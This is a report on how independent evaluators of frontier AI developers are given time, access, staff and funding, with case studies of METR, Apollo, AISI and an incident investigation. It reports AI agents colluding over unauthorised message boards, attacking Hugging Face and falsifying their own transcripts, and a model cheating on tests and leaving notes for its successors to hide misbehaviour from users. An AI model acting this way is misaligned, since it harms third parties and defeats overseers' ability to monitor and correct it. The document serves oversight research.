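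For AI, the equivalent of conversion time is the shortest plausible time between a dangerous change at a developer and serious harm. It would vary with the danger, as conversion time varies with the nuclear material. An AI agent that already runs inside the company with broad permissions could do damage within hours, so no written report would be quick enough and the company would need automated monitoring. A newly trained model with a dangerous skill may do little harm until the company releases it or gives it to many of its staff, which leaves days or weeks. A weak process for handling safety warnings might take months to cause an accident.

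There are no agreed values for these times, and they would be harder to estimate than the nuclear ones. The IAEA's conversion times are the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions because the chemistry and metalworking have not changed much, but the time an AI system needs to cause harm could shrink with each new model. A monitor would have to revise its estimate after every major release. The IAEA also defines how much missing material matters (8 kilograms for plutonium), while Brundage and colleagues note that AI has no such consensus on how large a change in capability should require a new certification.

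A monitor can still use the method with rough numbers. It could record and explain its estimate for each danger, then choose a reporting interval and lag that add up to less than that estimate. If the shortest time to harm were four months, quarterly reports with a one-month lag would only just be fast enough, and an annual audit would be far too slow even if the law required nothing more frequent.

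### What should start a review

A review before release has an obvious deadline and a decision it can change. But it misses the period when developers use powerful models internally before releasing them, and it misses any models they never release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes periodic assessments of a whole company as "much more promising" for the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gives one reason. If a future model misbehaved less often, testers without deep access to internal systems could not tell whether it had become safer or had learned to evade the company's monitoring. METR has a stake in this argument because it runs periodic assessments itself, but testers do need that access to tell the two apart.

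Periodic reviews cover internal use and let both sides plan staff and budgets. But they can miss a great deal, since a company might introduce a more capable model the week after the evidence period ends. Brundage and colleagues would hold such reviews once or twice a year, with extra ones after important events. An early description of AISI's approach to testing lists several such events, including a model beating the previous best on general tests during training, an existing model gaining web search or a longer context window, and outside researchers finding new ways to draw out a model's abilities. These are often better triggers than a launch date, because the risk can change without a launch.

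A review after an incident can examine real behaviour rather than behaviour in a test, and it can inform decisions about when to resume work and what to repair. Speed depends on preparation, because a monitor that still has to negotiate a contract may lose weeks while staff forget details and systems change. METR published its investigation of July's Hugging Face attack on 26 August 2026, according to its *Featured Research*.

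Continuous monitoring relies on automated checks, which could detect within minutes that someone had switched off a safeguard. The checks could not show whether the company had a good reason for switching it off, and they help only if a named person is required to read the alerts and can act on them.

The triggers work best together. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used updated answers to the questionnaire from its company-wide assessment earlier in the year, so it could focus on what had changed instead of asking OpenAI everything again. A developer with a regular monitor could handle most releases this way and save the full review for a model that differs greatly from the last one.

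### How long testers have had before recent releases

Outside testers usually get much less time than the standards recommend. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days are appropriate for most of the risks and methods the code covers. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is the most detailed public record of actual testing times. Miclchen compiled it from developers' and testers' documents with an AI model's help and checked only some of the entries.

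| Model and release date | Tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; first access four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Access seven days before release |
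| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Only GPT-5 reaches 20 business days, and only if the count runs from METR's first access to the release. SecureBio's time with Astra, also in 2026, was similarly short, at four business days. One company's longest continuous access for a tester was between two and three weeks, according to an entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

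The table probably doesn't represent the whole industry, because developers often don't disclose how long testers had. It also shows little about how testers used that time. Testers may need part of a seven-day window to get their tools working, and the version of the model they receive may differ from the one the company releases. The times for different testers are not directly comparable, since a set of biology questions may take less time than an investigation of whether a model deceives its users.

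Short testing windows have nevertheless left some evaluations incomplete. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deception by AI models, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI found a problem, but that AISI could not properly test the final version. OpenAI found in its own tests that the new safeguards worked, but no outsider had confirmed this. A schedule therefore needs time for a second test after the company has fixed any problems found in the first.

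Charnock and colleagues explain that testers with more time can design tests for the particular model, correct faulty ones and run them again, which makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability or report one that isn't there. But the developer has to assign staff to support them for longer and may have to delay the release, which competition makes expensive. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), Investing.com's summary of a Financial Times article, reported that eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said staff and outside groups had recently received only days for their assessments.

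Some testers get no access to a model before its release. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its limited release on 1 September 2026, although it gave access to similar US organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The British government said AISI was still working closely with Anthropic, and neither side disclosed whether AISI would get the model later, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A tester that relies on a company's goodwill may have no time to test a model before release, however carefully it plans its own work.

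Governments could make testing time more predictable. A US order asks developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, down from 90, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*. Thirty days would allow about 20 business days of testing. However, the arrangement is voluntary and 30 days is the maximum, so a company could offer only a week and still comply.

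### The timeline of METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report shows how long a broader review takes. In late 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each AI company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into public reports on the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to join a pilot.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) draws on evidence from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies agreed which confidential facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report and sent it to them a week before the planned publication date. METR made small corrections and additions in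 response, and published the report of more than 300 pages on 19 May.

The work took about 18 weeks, according to its lead author. That puts the start around 13 January, counting back from 19 May, and implies roughly five weeks of preparation, four weeks for the evidence period and nine weeks of analysis, private reports, company approval and writing. The reporting lag, from the end of the evidence period to publication, was 64 days. If time horizons doubled every four months, they grew by about 44 per cent in that time.

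Nine weeks is quick for a first attempt with four companies and no template to follow. Reviews with a smaller scope evidently aren't always much faster. METR's reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports cover only one company. Its review of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 12 March 2026, five weeks after the model's release. METR (2026), which reviews one section of Anthropic's February risk report, came out on 8 May, at least ten weeks after that report.

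METR did not time the Frontier Risk Report to the companies' release schedules. This helped it examine internal models, but also meant that no particular decision depended on the result. METR dated its conclusions to February and March and warned that it expected some risks to grow substantially in the following months, so readers could tell that the findings would go out of date. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise covering August to October 2026. Until at least the start of October, METR's latest industry-wide report therefore relied on evidence from March or earlier, which by then was at least six and a half months old. On the four-month doubling trend, time horizons would have roughly tripled in that time.

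A second round should go faster because METR can reuse its contracts, questionnaire and methods. The best place to look for time to save is the nine weeks after the evidence period. For example, METR could write the private reports while evidence is still coming in, and ask each company to approve sensitive facts as it supplies them instead of at the end.

### Whether deadlines make the work shallow

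Most of the cases above can be used to argue against tight deadlines. A tester with three days will run the tests it already has, and those are the least likely to reveal a new kind of problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating took time to understand, because METR had to identify the attempts and decide how to count them before its numbers were meaningful. A hurried report can also do more harm than no report if the company cites it as proof that outsiders checked the model.

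If a monitor waits until its report is thorough, the company may release the model in the meantime. The monitor can avoid some of this trade-off between speed and thoroughness by giving decision-makers a short, dated interim report first and a full report later. METR already does something similar. It gave preliminary results on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the release, and preliminary findings on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 14 November, five days before it published its full report.

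Interim reports are much better for raising alarms than for giving reassurance. If a tester finds on the second day that a model will explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, the developer can act before the other tests are finished. If the tester has found nothing after two days, the model may be safe or the tester may not have looked in the right place. An interim report should therefore describe any problems found so far, list the remaining tests and give the full report's due date. It should not give an overall verdict that the unfinished tests could overturn. By this standard, Apollo was right to refuse to assess Claude Opus 4.6 on the evidence it had, although this left Anthropic with no answer from Apollo before the launch.

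Monitors may find it awkward to reverse an interim finding in public, and readers may remember the first version and never see the second. Clearly labelling revisions helps, and makes a change of mind look like a normal part of the process. When Anthropic planned changes to its February risk report, METR published an updated review alongside the original, with an appendix describing how the two differed. METR also promised a further update if Anthropic's final changes materially affected its opinion.

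The harder problem is that the full report may arrive after the only decision that mattered. Developers can solve this by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that, at the US government's request, the company first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and planned to make it generally available in the following weeks. An interim report could inform the decision to start such a preview. The full report could then inform the wider release, provided that the company agrees beforehand not to release the model widely until it has read the report.

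## Agreeing scope, access, staff and funding before work starts

A staged release helps a monitor only if it can start work when the preview begins, and that depends on the agreement it has already signed. The two sides must use review time to negotiate anything the agreement leaves open. A monitor with 20 business days might wait three days for permission to read training logs, two for an interview and four for a second version of the model. If it can do little else while it waits, it loses almost half its time.

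Anything the developer refuses to provide leaves a gap in the monitor's conclusion. Suppose a developer claims that its model does not resist shutdown, and the model scores well on a test of this. The developer may have trained it to pass that particular test. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reported that John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI models, has argued that outsiders need material such as training data and evaluation logs to find out whether this happened. Without that material, a monitor can report the score but not how strongly it supports the developer's claim.

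### What to settle in the agreement

The agreement should first name the claim under review, the systems it covers and the dates. A narrow scope is acceptable if readers know about it. For example, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, and stated in its summary that it did not assess whether the model follows its intended goals.

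The two sides can then go through the evidence and working conditions one by one.

| Item | What to agree | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Models and checkpoints | Which released and unreleased models, which checkpoints (copies saved during training), and whether the monitor can switch off safeguards | The monitor cannot tell when a behaviour first appeared or what the safeguards are hiding |
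| Raw reasoning | Whether the monitor sees the model's full written reasoning or a summary | It is harder to tell a deliberate act from a mistake |
| Training data | Which datasets, and which records of what training rewarded | The monitor cannot tell whether training encouraged a behaviour |
| Logs | Which records of internal use and safety alerts, and for which dates | The conclusion covers behaviour in tests only |
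| Documents | Safety cases, incident reports and records of release decisions | The monitor cannot check whether the company followed its own policy |
| Internal messaging | Which channels the monitor can read and search | Warnings that staff never wrote up formally stay hidden |
| Interviews | Who picks the staff, whether managers attend, and whether staff can approach the monitor | The monitor hears only the company's preferred account |
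| Compute | How much computing power the monitor gets, when, and at whose expense | A clean result may only mean that the monitor ran too few tests |
| Devices and premises | Whose computers the monitor uses, where, and with what supervision | Work stops whenever a device or an escort is unavailable |

Strict rules about devices and premises can protect a developer's secrets, but they slow the work. CNA reported that in the OpenAI pilot of summer 2026, the METR and Redwood researchers had an escort on site and used company devices that never left the building. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described talks about having a developer's employees observe embedded teams at work. An observer might catch someone copying trade secrets, but an employee is unlikely to criticise a manager with an observer present.

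If a monitor runs its private test questions on the developer's computers, the developer could train its next model on them, even by accident, which would make the test worthless. *Position: Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' material inadequately and considers cryptography and special hardware as remedies. A simpler first step is for the developer to promise in the contract not to keep the monitor's questions or train on them.

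The agreement must also specify who may refuse a request and on what grounds. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That promise is valuable but hard to enforce, because Apollo cannot inspect withheld information. It would be easier to enforce if a named official outside the team under review had to give a written reason for each refusal within two business days. The monitor could then list the refusals in its report.

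### How much confidence each level of access supports

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which link a monitor's time and access to the confidence its conclusion warrants. Access to a model can be black-box, where the monitor sends requests and reads the responses, or white-box, where it can examine the model's internal workings in full. Grey-box access is in between.

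| Level | Time | Main access | What the monitor can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, including its written reasoning; an organisation chart and formal statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
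| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; safety cases and decision records; interviews across several departments | Negligence; favourable results that the company picked selectively; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the samples; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous access to internal messages about safety and security | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
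| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers; hardware inspections; several independent teams; short-notice visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A developer might claim to repeat its biology tests before every release. At AAL-1, the monitor reads the testing policy and largely accepts the company's statement that staff follow it. At AAL-2, the monitor reruns some of the tests and reads the records of a release decision. At AAL-3, it can follow the decision as managers make it. At AAL-4, it also looks for a secret version of the model that skipped the tests.

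In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. They gave very uncertain dates in 2027 for the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4. They estimated, also with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year.

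The levels affect deadlines as well as budgets. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so it cannot be done in the 20 business days before a release. A board that wants this much confidence has to commission most of the work before the final model exists, and then have the monitor check what has changed since.

Some earlier outside testing did not reach even the lowest level. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked readers not to think of it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, nobody formally expected its findings to inform a release, and it lacked the access needed for an audit.

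The scale's lists of what each level can detect are expert judgements, not measured success rates. Its levels also raise time, access and independence together, but a company could give a monitor four months and sensitive training data while allowing it to interview only a few chosen employees. A single AAL number would not show that mismatch, so a report should also describe time, access and independence separately.

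### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

The agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November 2026 are the most detailed public example of such terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said it would give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. Each assessor's access depends on its task. The details below come mainly from the OpenAI and Apollo announcements that Mowshowitz quotes at length.

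| Assessor | Task | Length and team, where reported | Main access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, six people | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and approved staff |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run |
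| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents and some researchers |
| Goodfire | Help OpenAI watch training runs and correct unwanted behaviour | – | Models' internal workings |

Apollo's task shows why access during training matters. According to UA.News, OpenAI had already found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. An outsider who tested only the finished model might have missed this. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect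 the reasoning behind it.

These claims are specific enough to check, but limits on access could change how the answers should be interpreted. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) says that Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. If Apollo finds no attempted subversion in six weeks of logs from two models, for example, readers would learn little about a third model or the month before.

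METR can choose what to investigate within the training run. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, so it can also reward cheating that looks like success. This makes the largest run a sensible place to look. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misbehaviour. The two organisations have preliminarily agreed on a second, wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they had not settled its scope when OpenAI announced the agreements.

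Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, and it does resemble what developers hire specialists to do when they lack expertise themselves. The work may still make the models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent check unless Goodfire also reaches its own conclusion about a safety claim.

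The September pledge was for ongoing, employee-like access, but the November agreements are short pilots on chosen technical questions. Mowshowitz observed that none of the four assesses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Transluce may come closest in 2027, when it intends to study how test results inform release decisions.

The limits on talking to staff have attracted the most criticism. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story republished by Boise State Public Radio. An employee therefore cannot use this channel to warn Apollo about a manager without the company finding out.

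Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Brundage and colleagues' scale places continuous access to relevant internal messages at AAL-3, so Altman's pledge implied a kind of access found only at the scale's upper levels. The pilots offer much less of this access, regardless of how good their technical evidence is.

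Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) added that OpenAI often approves each member of an assessor's team and gives different assessors very different amounts of time and access. The magazine argued that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on so much of what outsiders examine. Although the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, the terms the magazine criticised largely match those that Apollo and OpenAI announced.

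OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list and can request formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking timely safety claims.

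This defence has some merit, because Slack contains personal conversations and product plans that no assessor needs, and a narrow assessment can go deeper than a general review of the company. But OpenAI could have offered a searchable set of safety channels, or a confidential way for any employee to contact an assessor, without opening everything. The lack of an industry standard did not prevent either. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who called METR's scope extremely narrow, still thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step towards broader ones. That seems fair, as long as nobody treats this first step as fulfilling Altman's pledge.

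### The three dismissed employees

Access to staff is of little use to a monitor if the staff are afraid to talk. In October 2026, while OpenAI was still negotiating with assessors, it fired three employees who worked on safety. OpenAI said they had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information (CNBC, 2026).

Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

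Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right, and both could be partly true. An employee who gives an evaluator a useful document may also be breaking a confidentiality rule. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in enforcing such rules, since an evaluator may later work with its competitors. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could discourage other staff from helping monitors.

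Balesni also recalled that, in the week he left, he saw outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI for small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why they had to bargain after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

A contract can reduce these problems by listing what staff may share without asking permission and protecting them from punishment for sharing it in good faith. Staff should receive that list directly, because they can't rely on a contract they haven't seen. The contract should also name a deputy for the main contact, so that work doesn't stop if the main contact leaves.

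### Anthropic's appointment of Faculty

Anthropic instead announced a partner before it had settled the details. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), the company said that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch models develop in training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to staff.

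As described, this is broader than what OpenAI offered its assessors. But Anthropic said that many details were still undecided and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Until Anthropic or Faculty publishes the terms, outsiders can't check, for example, whether Faculty's evaluators can read internal messages or who can refuse their requests. More of OpenAI's terms are public, which is partly why they are easier to criticise.

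The main objection to Faculty is Accenture's other business with Anthropic. The two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 and run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide pointed out. If Accenture helps clients adopt Claude, a damaging report by Faculty could cost it sales as well as an evaluation contract. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. The case illustrates the incentive, but there is no evidence that Faculty has softened a finding.

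Anthropic will also pay for Faculty's work directly. It said it chose to do so because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out the contrast between that principle and the arrangement. Brundage and colleagues would allow a developer to pay for an audit at the two levels below AAL-3, but would require another source of funding at AAL-3. By that rule, Faculty could not provide high assurance under this arrangement even with complete access.

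There are still reasons to use Accenture. It knows how businesses use AI, and it has far more staff than the nonprofits. The deal is also not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reported that Anthropic planned to appoint other evaluators and that Accenture would work with other developers. METR, whose staff started work at Anthropic in October, has no such business with the company. If METR and Faculty examine some of the same claims separately, readers will be able to notice if one is consistently more lenient.

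### The open letter on independence

On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported its minimum conditions for an evaluating organisation:

- no frontier AI company owns or governs it
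- it has no other significant commercial business with those companies
- it accepts no payment or reward that depends on its findings

Accenture appears to fail the second condition because of the joint business group. Anthropic's direct payments to Faculty breach the third only if they depend on what Faculty finds. The minimum therefore allows a developer to pay its evaluator. This may be realistic while no other funding system exists, but it leaves the evaluator hoping for another contract.

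An organisation can meet all three conditions and still face doubts about its independence. AFP reported that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, doubt METR's independence because of its links to people who work at Anthropic or invest in it. METR takes no payment from AI companies and says that their executives do not fund it either. Personal ties are common in a small field where much of the expertise comes from the developers, so banning them all would exclude many of the best evaluators. Disclosing ties and setting rules about who works on which assessment would be more practical.

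Future rewards could also bias evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie warn about evaluators who still hold shares in a developer or later take jobs there. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that hoped for such an offer would have a strong reason to please the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. A contract could similarly bar the developer from buying the evaluator for a period after the report.

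### Who pays and how many assessments evaluators can staff

The leading evaluators are far smaller than the companies they assess. According to CNBC, METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

For METR, people are now probably scarcer than money. At $1 million each, $71 million would pay for about 70 AAL-2 audits, though METR also has to fund its research and the real cost could be higher. But if it placed six people at each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord, as it has at Anthropic, it would need 36 people, more than 70 per cent of its staff, not counting anyone needed to write industry-wide reports or develop new tests.

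Shorter assessments would need fewer people. Apollo's pilot uses six people for four months, or 24 person-months. Two teams of that size, 12 people in total, could cover all six companies in a year if each team did three assessments back to back. However, each company would have assessors inside for only a third of the year.

The developers' own security demands may make the shortage worse. Reuters reported that one measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would have little effect on teams that finish one four-month assessment before starting the next, but much more on the ongoing presence that Amodei and Altman promised. An expert in detecting deception, for example, could no longer divide each week between two companies.

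Evaluators can do more analysis with the same staff by giving some of it to AI agents. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack did this, but one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, found that the agents often missed key details or were overconfident, according to Mother Jones. People still have to check the results, so funding for AI agents cannot fully replace funding for staff.

Large firms can hire faster. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, which would average at least $400 million a year between them. For-profit start-ups are growing too. Vals AI, which tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million in new funding. But knowing how to measure a model's accounting ability does not necessarily help an evaluator judge whether the model is deceiving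 its developer. Some of the money is also going to organisations with commercial reasons to please AI companies, so a buyer may have to choose between an evaluator with enough staff and one with fewer conflicts of interest.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the test of independence is whether an evaluator would lose its business after an unfavourable report. Direct payment by the developer is quick to arrange but fails this test most clearly. Donations avoid this problem if the donors have no stake in the developers, but they can stop when donors' priorities change. Developers could instead pay into a common fund whose managers choose and pay the evaluators. A developer could not then reward a lenient evaluator with more work, although it could still obstruct a strict one by limiting access.

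Fathom, a policy nonprofit, has proposed that governments license independent verification organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Andrew Freedman, its chief executive, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". A bill that Fathom helped draft, introduced in Congress in July 2026, includes this proposal. California's governor signed two related bills in September, one creating a framework for these organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both. Licensing could exclude evaluators with serious conflicts of interest, but it would not by itself fund evaluations or train more evaluators.

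Until such a system exists, the agreement has to protect the evaluator's income. The developer should commit to a fixed fee and pay it on set dates, because a company that pays only after accepting the report can withhold money to get the report changed. The agreement should also reserve named staff and computing power for the whole assessment, including a second test after any repairs. Evaluators need to keep a few experienced people free of long assignments, or they will have nobody to send when a developer has a serious incident.

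## Investigating an incident quickly

OpenAI had such an incident in July 2026, while testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have had no contact began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, whose website hosts open-source AI models and data. The attack ended on 13 July.

OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It then agreed to let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, examine what the agents had done. They settled the terms on 29 July and started work at OpenAI's offices that evening. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*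 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The reporting lag was 44 days, compared with 64 for METR's Frontier Risk Report and 93 for the public summary of the OpenAI monitoring pilot.

### The terms of the investigation

The investigators had to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged them to misbehave. The first six resembled questions METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was reasonable because many of the test's tasks could not be completed in the intended way, and an agent given such a task has a strong reason to cheat.

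OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from 7 July or later. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they broke further into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not examine either. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned repairs were also out of scope.

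About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which the investigators could not use. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers had no access either. The investigators could read what the model had done, but could not test whether it would do the same in a slightly different situation. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The investigators could study the agents' logs only at the company's offices, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express.

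METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence. That amount is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire audit at their lowest level of assurance.

OpenAI let the investigators give a general description of the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI, citing its intellectual property, allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. According to a statement at the top of the public report, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

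Marking the paraphrases was a good solution, but readers still had to rely on someone else's interpretation of the agent's words. This matters because several findings depend on what an agent intended, for example whether it wanted to mislead people or only the test's automated scorer.

### How two days became six

OpenAI originally invited the investigators for two days. They went back twice because the first datasets were incomplete, and each visit changed their account of what had happened.

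| Visit | Transcripts available by the end | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 285 | A first account, without confident conclusions |
| 5 to 6 August | The same 285 | Approximate times for the agents' actions, a clearer view of their reasoning, and evidence that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15 to 16 August | About 1,300 | A nearly complete record, which showed how the agents had organised themselves and that they had falsified some of their own transcripts |

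On the first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts and part of the agents' message board. They asked for more and received about 200 more transcripts and a full copy of the board, which arrived late on the last day. They finished a draft outside the office on 1 August and warned OpenAI that they did not know how complete the evidence was.

OpenAI had selected these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. This is an obvious way to find the attackers, but it can miss agents that planned, advised or did earlier work that led to the attack. On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data. They also offered to continue with the data they had if they could describe its gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying that assembling the broader data would take substantially longer.

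The second visit showed how large the gap was. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched their transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found the agent for only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated this with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held about 30 per cent of the agents' activity. It then collected a broader set of transcripts and invited the investigators back.

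For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. This let the investigators follow a project from one agent to the next. They found the falsified transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. They also learned that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work. According to The Indian Express, Cotra said the team understood the agents' complex organisation only on its last day in the building.

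A report based on the two planned days could have appeared in early August, but it would have missed some of the most important findings. Getting the right data sooner would have been a better way to save time. An investigator should first ask for a complete list of the agents and messages involved, before reading any transcripts in detail. The investigator should then use a random sample to check whether the transcripts match the list. The investigators could not run that check properly on their first visit because they received the full message board so late.

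The investigators spent less than half of the 28 days between the agreement and publication working at OpenAI's offices. They waited about ten days in total for OpenAI's comments on successive drafts, although the company also used some of that time to collect data. The process was quick after the last visit. The investigators submitted a revised report on 19 August, received comments and redactions the next day, and had OpenAI's final changes by the 24th.

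### More evidence than people could read

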